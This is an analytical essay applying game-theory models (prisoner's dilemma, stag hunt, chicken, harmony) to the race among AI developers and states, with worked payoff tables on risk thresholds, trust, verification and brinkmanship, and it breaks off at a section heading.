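# Prisoner's dilemma, chicken or fatal one-shot game: models of the AI safety race and the sincerity of developers

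## The race reduced to two choices and four outcomes

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competing to build artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of work. Writers on AI policy call this competition a race, and they worry that a company that takes time to make its system safe may fall behind a rival. The companies' leaders share some of that worry. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they have continued to build quickly.

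At first it is hard to see why anyone would build something he thinks may kill everyone, himself included. Perhaps he does not really think so. Or perhaps he thinks a rival would build it anyway, so that by stopping alone he would lose the lead and save nobody. The same company can have leaders who want to win and leaders who want to be cautious. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who urged caution because society may not be ready.

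Whether a developer's warnings about AI are consistent with building it depends on what the developer stands to gain or lose from each choice, given what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers several simple models of such situations. Many commentators use the best known, the prisoner's dilemma. Three others also deserve attention, and they lead to different advice.

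### Players, choices, outcomes

The simplest model has two players of equal strength, which here are two firms. Much of the literature uses states instead. Abraham and colleagues model two countries, with the United States and China in mind, and *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an early essay on the subject, also models states, on the grounds that governments will end up controlling the technology. The arithmetic is the same for firms and states, but two firms in one country have a government above them that can hold them to their promises if it chooses to act. States have no such authority above them, which is the starting point of the political scientist Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

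Each player chooses once, either to race, which means developing at full speed, or to pause, which means holding back for the sake of safety. Both choose at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. (A later section covers repeated play, which changes the game considerably.) There are four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, or, from one player's side, it races alone or pauses alone.

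"Pause" can mean slowing down or stopping. In the RAND model, a country that chooses the slower option still develops AI, and one of the two countries is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. In the payoffs below, if both sides pause, nobody builds the dangerous system and nobody gains or loses. Results about agreeing to slow down may therefore not apply to agreeing to stop, and vice versa.

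A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it may be bad for both players.

Leaving out one of the four outcomes can bias the analysis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the case in which neither built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The argument "if we don't build it, they will" covers only the outcomes in which the rival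 races, so it also leaves out the one in which both sides pause.

### Four games from two questions

The type of game depends on each player's best reply if its rival pauses and its best reply if its rival races. If racing is best in both cases, but both players would rather both pause than both race, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the best reply is to do whatever the rival does, they are in a stag hunt. If it is to do the opposite, they are in a game of chicken. If pausing is best in both cases, there is no dilemma. Oye points out that when the players meet only once, only the order in which they rank the outcomes matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

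In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's outcomes rank from best to worst as race alone, both pause, both race, and pause alone. Racing, the equivalent of defecting, is dominant, so both players race and get their third choice when they could have had their second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row to see whether they would reach the equilibrium. The two did not always defect. Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that this was no evidence against defecting in a game played only once. Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) later reported six experiments and analyses on how well game theory fits the way people actually play and bargain.

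The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of the two prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Two suspects sit in separate cells. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve moderate terms, and if both keep silent, the prosecutor can get only a light sentence for each on a lesser charge. Each does better to confess, whatever the other does. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

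In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to predict the rival's choice as it would in the stag hunt or chicken.

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters surround a stag and will eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs after a passing rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as follows: both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly wider definition, in which the two middle outcomes may tie or change places.) There are two equilibria, both pause and both race, and both players prefer the first, but they can still fail to reach it. Jervis, who applied the story to disarmament, writes that a hunter might doubt his companions because one of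 them may not understand the situation, may lose his self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or may distrust somebody else in the party. A hunter who voices these doubts makes the problem worse, because the others then have grounds to doubt him. Jervis adds that players in the prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. Only the defensive reasons remain in the stag hunt, which is why theorists also call it an assurance or trust game.

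*A Theory of International AI Coordination* calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a stag hunt. It is not, because a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. The mistake may come from the paper's worked example, in which one actor gets −4.91 if it cooperates while the other defects and −10.1 if both defect. The other actor's corresponding payoffs are −7.49 and −10.4. With those numbers cooperation is the better reply to a defector, but then the game is no longer a stag hunt. The mistake would matter in practice because anyone who believes that pausing is dominant has no reason to check what the rival is doing, and checking is most of the problem in a stag hunt.

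Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. From best to worst, each player ranks the outcomes as racing alone, both pausing, pausing alone, and both racing, which is equivalent to the collision. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959), observed that people think the game decadent when irresponsible boys play it, but wise and courageous when their own side's statesmen play it with hundreds of millions of lives. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a history of such models in international relations, trace its use in the study of crises to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1960s and to Glenn Snyder's work of 1971. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player races and the other pauses, and a third in which each chooses at random with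 fixed odds. Each player wants to be the one that races, but the rankings don't determine which one it will be.

In the remaining case, racing is likely to ruin whoever does it. If the danger is so great that no player gains by racing alone, the game is a fatal game. By that test every stag hunt between AI developers is also fatal, since neither player gains by breaking a joint pause. In the extreme case, pausing is better even when the rival races, so pausing is dominant and the game is one of harmony. The term "harmony" comes from Oye, who illustrates it with a believer in free trade who wants his country's borders open whatever other countries do. Oye's test is a little stricter, since it requires a player to prefer pausing alone to racing alone. Here, a game counts as harmony if pausing is always the best reply.

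Oye also describes deadlock, in which each player would rather both race than both pause. No bargain can help them, because they have no shared goal. He cites Harrison Wagner, another international relations scholar, who advises people studying a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the two parties failed to reach a goal they shared.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of test scenarios for AI models, count twelve distinct games with two symmetric players, two choices and no tied payoffs. They match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Real cases are harder to classify. They had a language model go through 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. It marked 604 as involving several parties with strategic choices to make, and each of those fitted about three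 different games on average. They told the model to be inclusive, which raises the average. Even so, a verbal description of a risk is seldom enough to identify the game without the payoffs.

### One set of payoffs

Five quantities are enough. W is the value to a player of winning the race safely, and L is the value to it of a rival's winning safely, which will usually be negative. D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, meaning an outcome of AI development that ruins every player, winner and loser alike, up to human extinction. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one developer races and p2 if both do. The four outcomes are then worth:

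- both pause: 0
- race alone: (1 − p1)W − p1·D
- pause alone: (1 − p1)L − p1·D
- both race: (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 − p2·D

If only one player races, it wins and the player that paused loses, unless there is a catastrophe. A catastrophe harms both, because pausing doesn't protect a player from its rival's system. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected payoff without a catastrophe is halfway between W and L.

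Let W = 10, L = −10 and D = 90, so that losing is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad. Nobody has measured these values, and they only illustrate how the model behaves. With a risk of 5%, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Only the two risks change in the table.

| p1 | p2 | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
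| 5% | 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 0 | −22.5 | −14 | Chicken |
| 50% | 90% | −40 | 0 | −81 | −50 | Harmony (pausing dominant) |

In each row, a developer's best reply to a rival that pauses depends on whether it prefers racing alone to both pausing. Its best reply to a rival that races depends on whether it prefers both racing to pausing alone.

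If the risk is 5% whether one or both players race, each player does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the risk is 20%, a player that breaks a joint pause drops from 0 to −10, so it prefers to keep the pause. But if its rival is already racing, joining in adds no risk and gives it an even chance of winning, which raises its payoff from −26 to −18. A player that thinks the risk is very high can therefore still end up racing.

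The game is chicken only if the second racer adds to the danger. In the third row, its entry raises the risk from 5% to 25%, which outweighs the chance of winning. With these values and p1 at 5%, the best reply to a racing rival switches from racing to pausing once p2 passes roughly 15.6%. A plausible reason for such an increase in risk is that two developers who fear each other will both skimp on safety. The 2018 essay likewise assumes that harmful AI is most likely when both sides defect. In Abraham and colleagues' model, however, one accelerating country is enough to cause the full shared loss, so chicken cannot arise. They list extra risk from a second racer among the changes that would alter the game.

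In the last row pausing is dominant but not safe. A developer that pauses while its rival races can expect −50, and racing would not improve that.

The choice of L affects whether deadlock can occur. Here W and L cancel out, so both racing can never be worth more than 0, and deadlock is impossible. Suppose instead that a firm would not much mind losing, so that L = −2, and that it puts both risks at 2%. Racing alone is then worth 8, both racing about 2.1, both pausing 0 and pausing alone about −3.8. This firm prefers the race to a joint pause, even though catastrophe is still nine times as bad as winning is good.

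Both rivals can end up racing even if only one of them is optimistic about the risk. Suppose one firm puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, regardless of who races, and W, L and D keep their original values. Racing is dominant for the optimist. The worried firm would never break a joint pause, but it knows the optimist will race, and its best reply is to race too. Both firms race, although each would prefer that both pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of case a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the result depends on the worried player knowing how the other ranks the outcomes.

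### Two senses of sincerity

People who accuse an AI developer of hypocrisy may doubt its stated beliefs or its stated preferences. A developer is sincere in belief if its private estimate of the risk matches the one it states, and sincere in preference if it would accept, if offered, the joint slowdown it says it wants. A firm can be sincere in one sense but not the other. The firm with L = −2 might honestly report its 2% estimate and then turn down any slowdown it was offered. A firm that has fallen behind might exaggerate the danger yet really want everyone to slow down so that it could catch up.

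A developer's decision to keep building reveals little about its beliefs unless the observer has some idea of which game it is playing. Suppose the developer values winning, losing and catastrophe as in the table. If it claims a 5% risk of catastrophe and races, it is doing what anyone in that prisoner's dilemma would do. If it claims 20% and races, its conduct makes sense only if it expects its rival to race too. In that stag hunt, pausing is the better choice as long as the developer puts the chance that its rival races below five in nine, or about 56%. In the chicken row, racing is the better choice as long as that chance is below about 37%. Fear that a rival will race is therefore a reason to race in the stag hunt but a reason to pause in chicken. In the harmony row, no expectation about the rival can justify racing, so a developer that claims those risks and builds anyway either does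 not believe its own figures or values the outcomes very differently.

In all four rows both pause beats both race, so a developer in any of these games can truthfully say that it would like everyone to slow down. How far others can rely on that statement depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma a developer may sincerely want an agreement and still gain by breaking it, so its willingness to accept enforcement is better evidence of what it will do than its signature. In a stag hunt it would keep the agreement as long as it trusted the other side to do the same. In chicken it is tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and has a further motive for talking about danger, since a frightened rival may pause alone. In harmony it needs no agreement and could pause today. A developer in deadlock that calls for a joint slowdown is misrepresenting its own wishes, though it may be honest about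 the risk.

Developers who quantify the danger tend to give one number for catastrophe as a whole, but the model requires two. A developer that says "5%" may mean the risk if it builds alone. In that case p2 could be 5%, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or 25%, which would make it chicken.

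## How the risk of catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually point to how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024). He describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were two or three decades ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 292 soldiers while killing between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in superintelligence could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear forces. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments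 that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much they could gain by getting there first. Each would want to break the treaty and would expect the other to break it.

He does not dismiss the danger. He wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems are safe. If the lead is only two months, he expects the country to race ahead without stopping.

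Others apply the same model to companies. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had just signed a petition saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reprinted the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

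That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because pausing alone is the worst outcome in a stag hunt too. The two games differ in whether a developer would keep racing if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped. Aschenbrenner thinks a state would. The petition's signers did not say what their companies would do.

### Where racing alone stops paying

The answer depends on the risk. Keep the payoffs W, L and D, and suppose that the probability of catastrophe is the same whether one developer races or both do, so that a single p replaces p1 and p2. Racing alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, and both pausing is worth 0. Racing alone is better if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which is the same as

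p < W / (W + D)

The crossover is at 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad (as in the earlier examples), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A developer can therefore think a catastrophe very unlikely and still not want to break a joint pause.

Above the crossover, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, as in the earlier example with a 20% risk. Racing is then worth (1 − p)(W − L)/2 more than pausing alone, which is positive as long as winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain. The game is therefore a stag hunt. Below the crossover, it is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both players prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

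L does not appear in the formula because a developer deciding whether to break a joint pause compares two outcomes, and its rival wins in neither. However terrible a Chinese victory would be for the United States, the United States has no reason on that account to break a pause that China is keeping, though it does have a reason to worry about whether China is keeping the pause.

When the risk is low, the loser's payoff determines whether the game is a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. With W = 10, D = 90 and L = −2, the game is a deadlock if the risk is below about 4.3%, because a firm then prefers the race to a joint pause. It is a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

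Some people may put W much higher. A company head who hopes that AI will cure ageing in his lifetime might value winning as much as he dreads a catastrophe, which moves the crossover to 50%. But he would also benefit from a cure found by a rival's AI, so his L is high as well. With W = 90, L = 80 and D = 90, he would rather both companies raced than both paused at any risk up to about 49%. His problem is then hardly a prisoner's dilemma, because he doesn't want the joint pause.

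The formula assumes that a lone racer always wins, that a joint pause is worth nothing, that a second racer adds no danger, and that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent its creation. Some of these assumptions make the prisoner's dilemma look more likely than it is. For example, if a pause only postpones the technology, and a safe version that arrives later is worth 5 to each player, then with W = 10 and D = 90 the crossover falls from 10% to 5%.

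The assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe matters even more. Suppose instead that the loser's system can also ruin everyone, and that each system fails independently with probability p. With W = 10, L = −10 and D = 90, the game is then a stag hunt only if p is between 10% and about 11%. Above that, pausing is the best reply even to a rival who races, because the added danger from a second system outweighs the chance of winning.

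### Slowing down instead of stopping

In the simple model, both players stop. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a player that pauses only goes more slowly, and somebody always reaches AGI. Whoever gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower side still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. As soon as anyone races, both players bear a cost c, which stands for the shared risk. The expected payoffs are:

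- both pause: (A + B)/2
- race alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- pause alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c
- both race: (A + B)/2 − c

A player that breaks a joint pause raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game, and its outcomes are ranked as in a stag hunt. A player whose rival is already racing gets the same gain from racing too, with no additional loss, because it has to bear c anyway.

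For illustration, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2. The gain is then 0.3 × 60 = 18.

| c | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 60 | 42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 40 | 22 | Stag hunt |

The game can also change while the danger stays the same. With c at 10, raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the gain to 6 and produces a stag hunt. A rule or a technical fact that stops developers from getting far ahead by cutting corners would have this effect.

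Here the loser's payoff does affect the crossover. With c = 20, the game is a stag hunt if B is 40, but if B drops to 10, the gain rises to 27 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A joint slowdown still ends with a winner and a loser, so a player that fears losing has a reason to cheat that it would not have if everyone had stopped. Under proposals for pacing, companies would keep building, but more slowly. They would give up less than in a halt and may be more willing to sign such an agreement, but the fear of coming second would give them more reason to break it.

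Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that a state can pause and still win. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Under their formulas, two equally strong states prefer to pause once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. In the simple model, the threshold at the same risk is 5.7 times. Their threshold is lower mainly because each state still has an even chance of a safe win when both pause, and so has more to lose by racing.

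Roussel and colleagues call the region below the crossover the Preemption world, in which both states race, and the region above it the Trust world, which is a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, pausing becomes the better reply even to a racing rival. Doubling their measure of technological uncertainty roughly halves the crossover, from 1.6 to 0.8, and so does cutting the winner's advantage by 30%. No single figure for the crossover deserves much confidence, since it changes this much with the assumptions. But in all three models, a large enough shared danger removes the temptation to break a joint pause.

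### How much trust a pause requires

Removing that temptation is not enough to stop a race, because the stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both developers race. In the earlier example with a risk of 20%, a developer gets −10 from racing alone, −18 if both race, −26 from pausing alone and 0 if both pause. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, the developer's expected payoff is −26(1 − q) from pausing and −10q − 18(1 − q) from racing. Pausing is better if 10q is greater than 8(1 − q), so the developer should pause only if it believes q is above 8/18, or about 44%.

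If two developers each think the other is 40% likely to pause, both will therefore race, even though each would have kept to a joint pause. Each will also think that the other's decision to race has confirmed its suspicions.

The trust required depends on the risk and on how much a developer fears losing. In the table, W is 10 and D is 90. In the last column, L is −90, so losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

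| Risk | Loss from breaking a joint pause | Trust required, L = −10 | Trust required, L = −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 5 | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 10 | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 20 | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Just above the crossover, a developer needs to be nearly certain that its rival will pause, so a stag hunt with a risk of 12% would look much like a prisoner's dilemma in practice. The fear of losing does not affect where the crossover is, but it has a large effect on how certain the developer must be. Aschenbrenner's warnings about an authoritarian victory are therefore relevant even if the game is a stag hunt, because a developer that fears such a victory needs more trust in its rival before it will pause.

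Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both pause, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. (Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, it makes pausing dominant.) With the payoffs as described, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is greater than one in nine. They add that the required trust falls as the gap between the payoffs for both pausing and both racing widens.

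This is right if the gap widens because catastrophe becomes more likely or worse, but the required trust rises if the gap widens because losing becomes worse. In the 20% row, lowering L from −10 to −90 widens the gap from 18 to 50 and raises the required trust from 44% to 80%. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as extinction. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It builds because 10% is less than 20%, though it expects to gain nothing from victory beyond its own survival.

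### Enforcement and verification

An agreement faces different problems in the two games. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish verification, which tells each side whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough. With a risk of 20% and L at −10, an inspection that raises a developer's confidence that its rival will pause from 40% to 50% changes the developer's best choice from racing to pausing, even without a penalty for cheating.

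The same inspection achieves nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that is certain its rival has paused still gains by racing. At a risk of 5% it gains 5, so a penalty that it is sure to suffer must exceed 5 to remove the temptation. A penalty between 5 and 9.5 turns the game into a stag hunt, and one above 9.5 makes pausing dominant. If the developer has only an even chance of being caught, these thresholds double, and the lower one then equals the whole value of winning, 10. The penalty must also be imposed in time, since nobody may be able to punish a developer that has already won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing about states, conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to punish even quite small violations. They found few concrete proposals for it and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Enforcement is easier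 among firms within one country, because their government can fine them or shut down a project.

Katzke and Futerman think that states could manage with imperfect verification and little enforcement. Superintelligence currently requires huge data centres, which other states can see, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supply further evidence. They see a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than any technical one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may also help them against the state they are inspecting. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to matter less for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian work and would not yet be part of the economy.

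That argument is weaker for companies. The training run that produces a firm's next commercial model may also be its next step towards superintelligence, so an inspector could not just look for a separate project. But companies have one advantage over states, because a regulator or auditor could examine their secrets without passing them on to competitors.

A developer may not know which of the two games its rival is playing. If the developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%, the rival will want to cheat even though the developer does not. Verification would expose the cheating but might not prevent it, so there is a case for some enforcement even among players who believe they are in a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend both verification and enforcement, especially if racing is more attractive than they think.

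### The size of the prize

Halving W lowers the crossover as much as doubling D. If winning is worth 5 instead of 10 and D stays at 90, the crossover falls from 10% to about 5.3%. A critic can therefore strengthen the case against racing by arguing that the prize is smaller than it looks, without showing that AI is more dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do this by questioning whether the first state to build AGI would get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all others. Progress may be gradual, with no single step that brings dominance, so the advantage would depend on the size of the lead. Large leads are hard to keep. Followers can often catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, partly by training their own models on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal the model, and in 2025 AI companies' security was generally thought too weak to keep out a determined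 state. A state about to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A wide gap could still open if AI systems improved their successors and progress became very rapid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case no one would have the advantage.

They illustrate their case with a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, both pausing 3, both racing 2 and pausing alone 0. They then lower the value of both racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and that of racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about the prize. They write that racing is now no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as pausing against a rival that pauses and better against one that races. The table becomes a stag hunt only in the last step, when they raise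 the value of both pausing from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but without this step both pausing would not even rank above racing alone. Someone who accepts all their doubts about the prize but expects little from cooperation could still favour racing.

Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage is what makes the race dangerous. Rivals who see it coming may attack before the project is finished, or keep pace by stealing the research. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Only extremely fast progress could give one state such a lead, and that would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, a few people would have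 the means to overthrow its constitution.

This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who shares the premise. It is a less complete reply to a company that is racing for profit and expects no such advantage, because a smaller prize also means smaller dangers. And the concentration of power, a cost to a democratic state, might look like a benefit to the firm that gained it. Of the three dangers, loss of control applies most directly to firms.

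Players act on the payoffs they believe they face. Roussel and colleagues make this point about how much harm a catastrophe would do. In the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 (2025) makes it about the prize, arguing that claims about what AGI would deliver need not be true to drive the race, as long as the people who decide whether to build it believe them. Overfishing eventually destroys the fishery, and with it the reward for overfishing, but nothing similar reduces the apparent reward for building AGI first. The author therefore expects the prisoner's dilemma to persist, but concedes that it would become a stag hunt if the racers came to expect that they would lose control of what they built.

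Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are already moving in this direction, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, the public and officials, who may not share the views of the people who decide whether to race. Perceptions can also move the other way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, warn that a state that starts racing may convince its rivals that they must race too.

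If two developers both believe the risk of catastrophe is 5% when it is really 20%, they will race as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections will not stop them. Evidence that their systems are harder to control than they thought might stop them, but only if both accept it and each knows that the other has, since even a worried developer will race if it expects its rival to.

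## When the race is a game of chicken

In chicken, a developer whose rival refuses to stop does best to give way, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt it does best to race too. Giving way is best only if a second racer adds so much danger that near-certain defeat is better than an even chance of winning.

Suppose the rival is already racing, and losing is as bad as winning is good, so that L = −W. By joining in, a developer swaps defeat for an even chance of victory. This is worth (1 − p1)W, because the rival would have won safely only with probability 1 − p1. The price is the added danger, (p2 − p1)D. Giving way is therefore better if

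p2 > p1 + (1 − p1)W/D

With W = 10, D = 90 and p1 = 5%, that gives the 15.6% mentioned earlier. Racing alone must also beat a joint pause, which requires p1 to be below 10%. So the technology has to be fairly safe when one developer races and much more dangerous when two do.

L had no effect on the crossover between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but it strongly affects how high p2 must be for a developer to give way. With the other values unchanged, p2 must exceed about 11% if L is −2, and about 46% if L is −50. If L is −90, losing is as bad as a catastrophe, and no value of p2 makes a developer give way. Chicken is therefore unlikely between states that see each other's victory as the end of everything they value, and more plausible between two firms in the same country.

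### Whether a second racer adds danger

A developer with no close rival can spend months testing its system, while one in a close race may feel it has to skip the tests. The Financial Times interviewed more than 20 researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists, and several thought that competition and the speed of progress made cuts to safety measures more likely, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). They may well be right about the direction of the effect, but the race is a game of chicken only if the effect is also large, around ten percentage points in this example.

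A second racer also adds a second system that can fail. If each system independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, which is below the 15.6% needed for chicken. When L = −W, independent failures can never produce chicken by themselves. A developer would give way only if each system's risk were above W/D, or 11.1%, and at that level it would not want to race alone either. Corner-cutting and a second system together can produce chicken more easily. If competition raises each system's risk from 5% to just over 8%, the combined risk passes 15.6%.

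However, a lone developer might go at full speed anyway, for the profits or because it suspects a secret rival, and then p1 is as high as p2. Or the loser's system may not matter, as assumed in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher. In either case, a second racer adds no danger, so the race is not a game of chicken.

### Who gives way

In the earlier example of chicken, with p1 at 5% and p2 at 25%, a developer gets 5 from racing alone, 0 if both pause, −14 from pausing alone and −22.5 if both race. The game has two equilibria, and in each, one developer races while the other pauses. The one that pauses would lose 8.5 more by racing too, and the one that races would lose 5 by pausing, so neither has a reason to change.

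Either developer can therefore prevent a joint race by pausing, and it will do so if it is sure the other will keep racing. They disagree only about which of them should pause.

If neither knows what the other will do, there is a third equilibrium. Let r be the probability that the rival races. A developer can expect 5(1 − r) − 22.5r from racing and −14r from pausing, and the two are equal when r is 5/13.5, or about 37%. If each races with that probability, both race about 14% of the time and exactly one races about 47% of the time. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 5.8%. Each can expect −5.2, slightly worse than the −4.5 they would average by tossing a coin to decide which one races. No company would decide at random, and the 37% is better understood as each developer's uncertainty about the other.

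Oddly, this equilibrium becomes safer as a joint race becomes more dangerous. In the table, p1 stays at 5%.

| p2 | Chance that each races | Chance that both race | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 93% | 86% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 37% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 14% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The argument for nuclear deterrence is similar and has the same weakness, because both depend on the players knowing how great the danger is. If both developers think p2 is 16% when it is really 50%, each still races 93% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is about 44%.

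### Brinkmanship

Since racing alone is worth 19 more than pausing alone, each developer has a strong motive to convince the other that it won't stop. Thomas Schelling analysed such contests with nuclear crises in mind. A superpower could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would be destroying itself. But it could take steps that made an accidental war more likely, and leave its opponent to choose between backing down and sharing the risk. This tactic, called brinkmanship, favours the side that seems more willing to bear the risk.

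A developer can also gain by being visibly unable to stop. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, described a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. A developer could do much the same by signing contracts for data centres that would be ruinous to cancel. In the example, once the contracts lower its payoff from pausing by 8.5, racing is its best choice whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this will pause. But if both developers sign such contracts before hearing of the other's, both will race, at a risk of 25%.

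In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes that the company has been "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes this to its belief in universal prosperity. That may be the whole reason, but such purchases still make stopping more expensive, and rivals can see them.

Glenn Snyder contrasted chicken with the prisoner's dilemma in a 1971 article on international politics. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would like to cooperate but don't trust each other enough to do so, whereas in chicken each is trying to prevail over the other. A reputation for recklessness is therefore useful only in chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, a commitment to race gains nothing because the rival is going to race anyway. In the stag hunt with a risk of 20%, the commitment does harm, because a rival that would have kept to a joint pause now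 races, and both get −18 instead of 0.

### Reasons to misstate the danger

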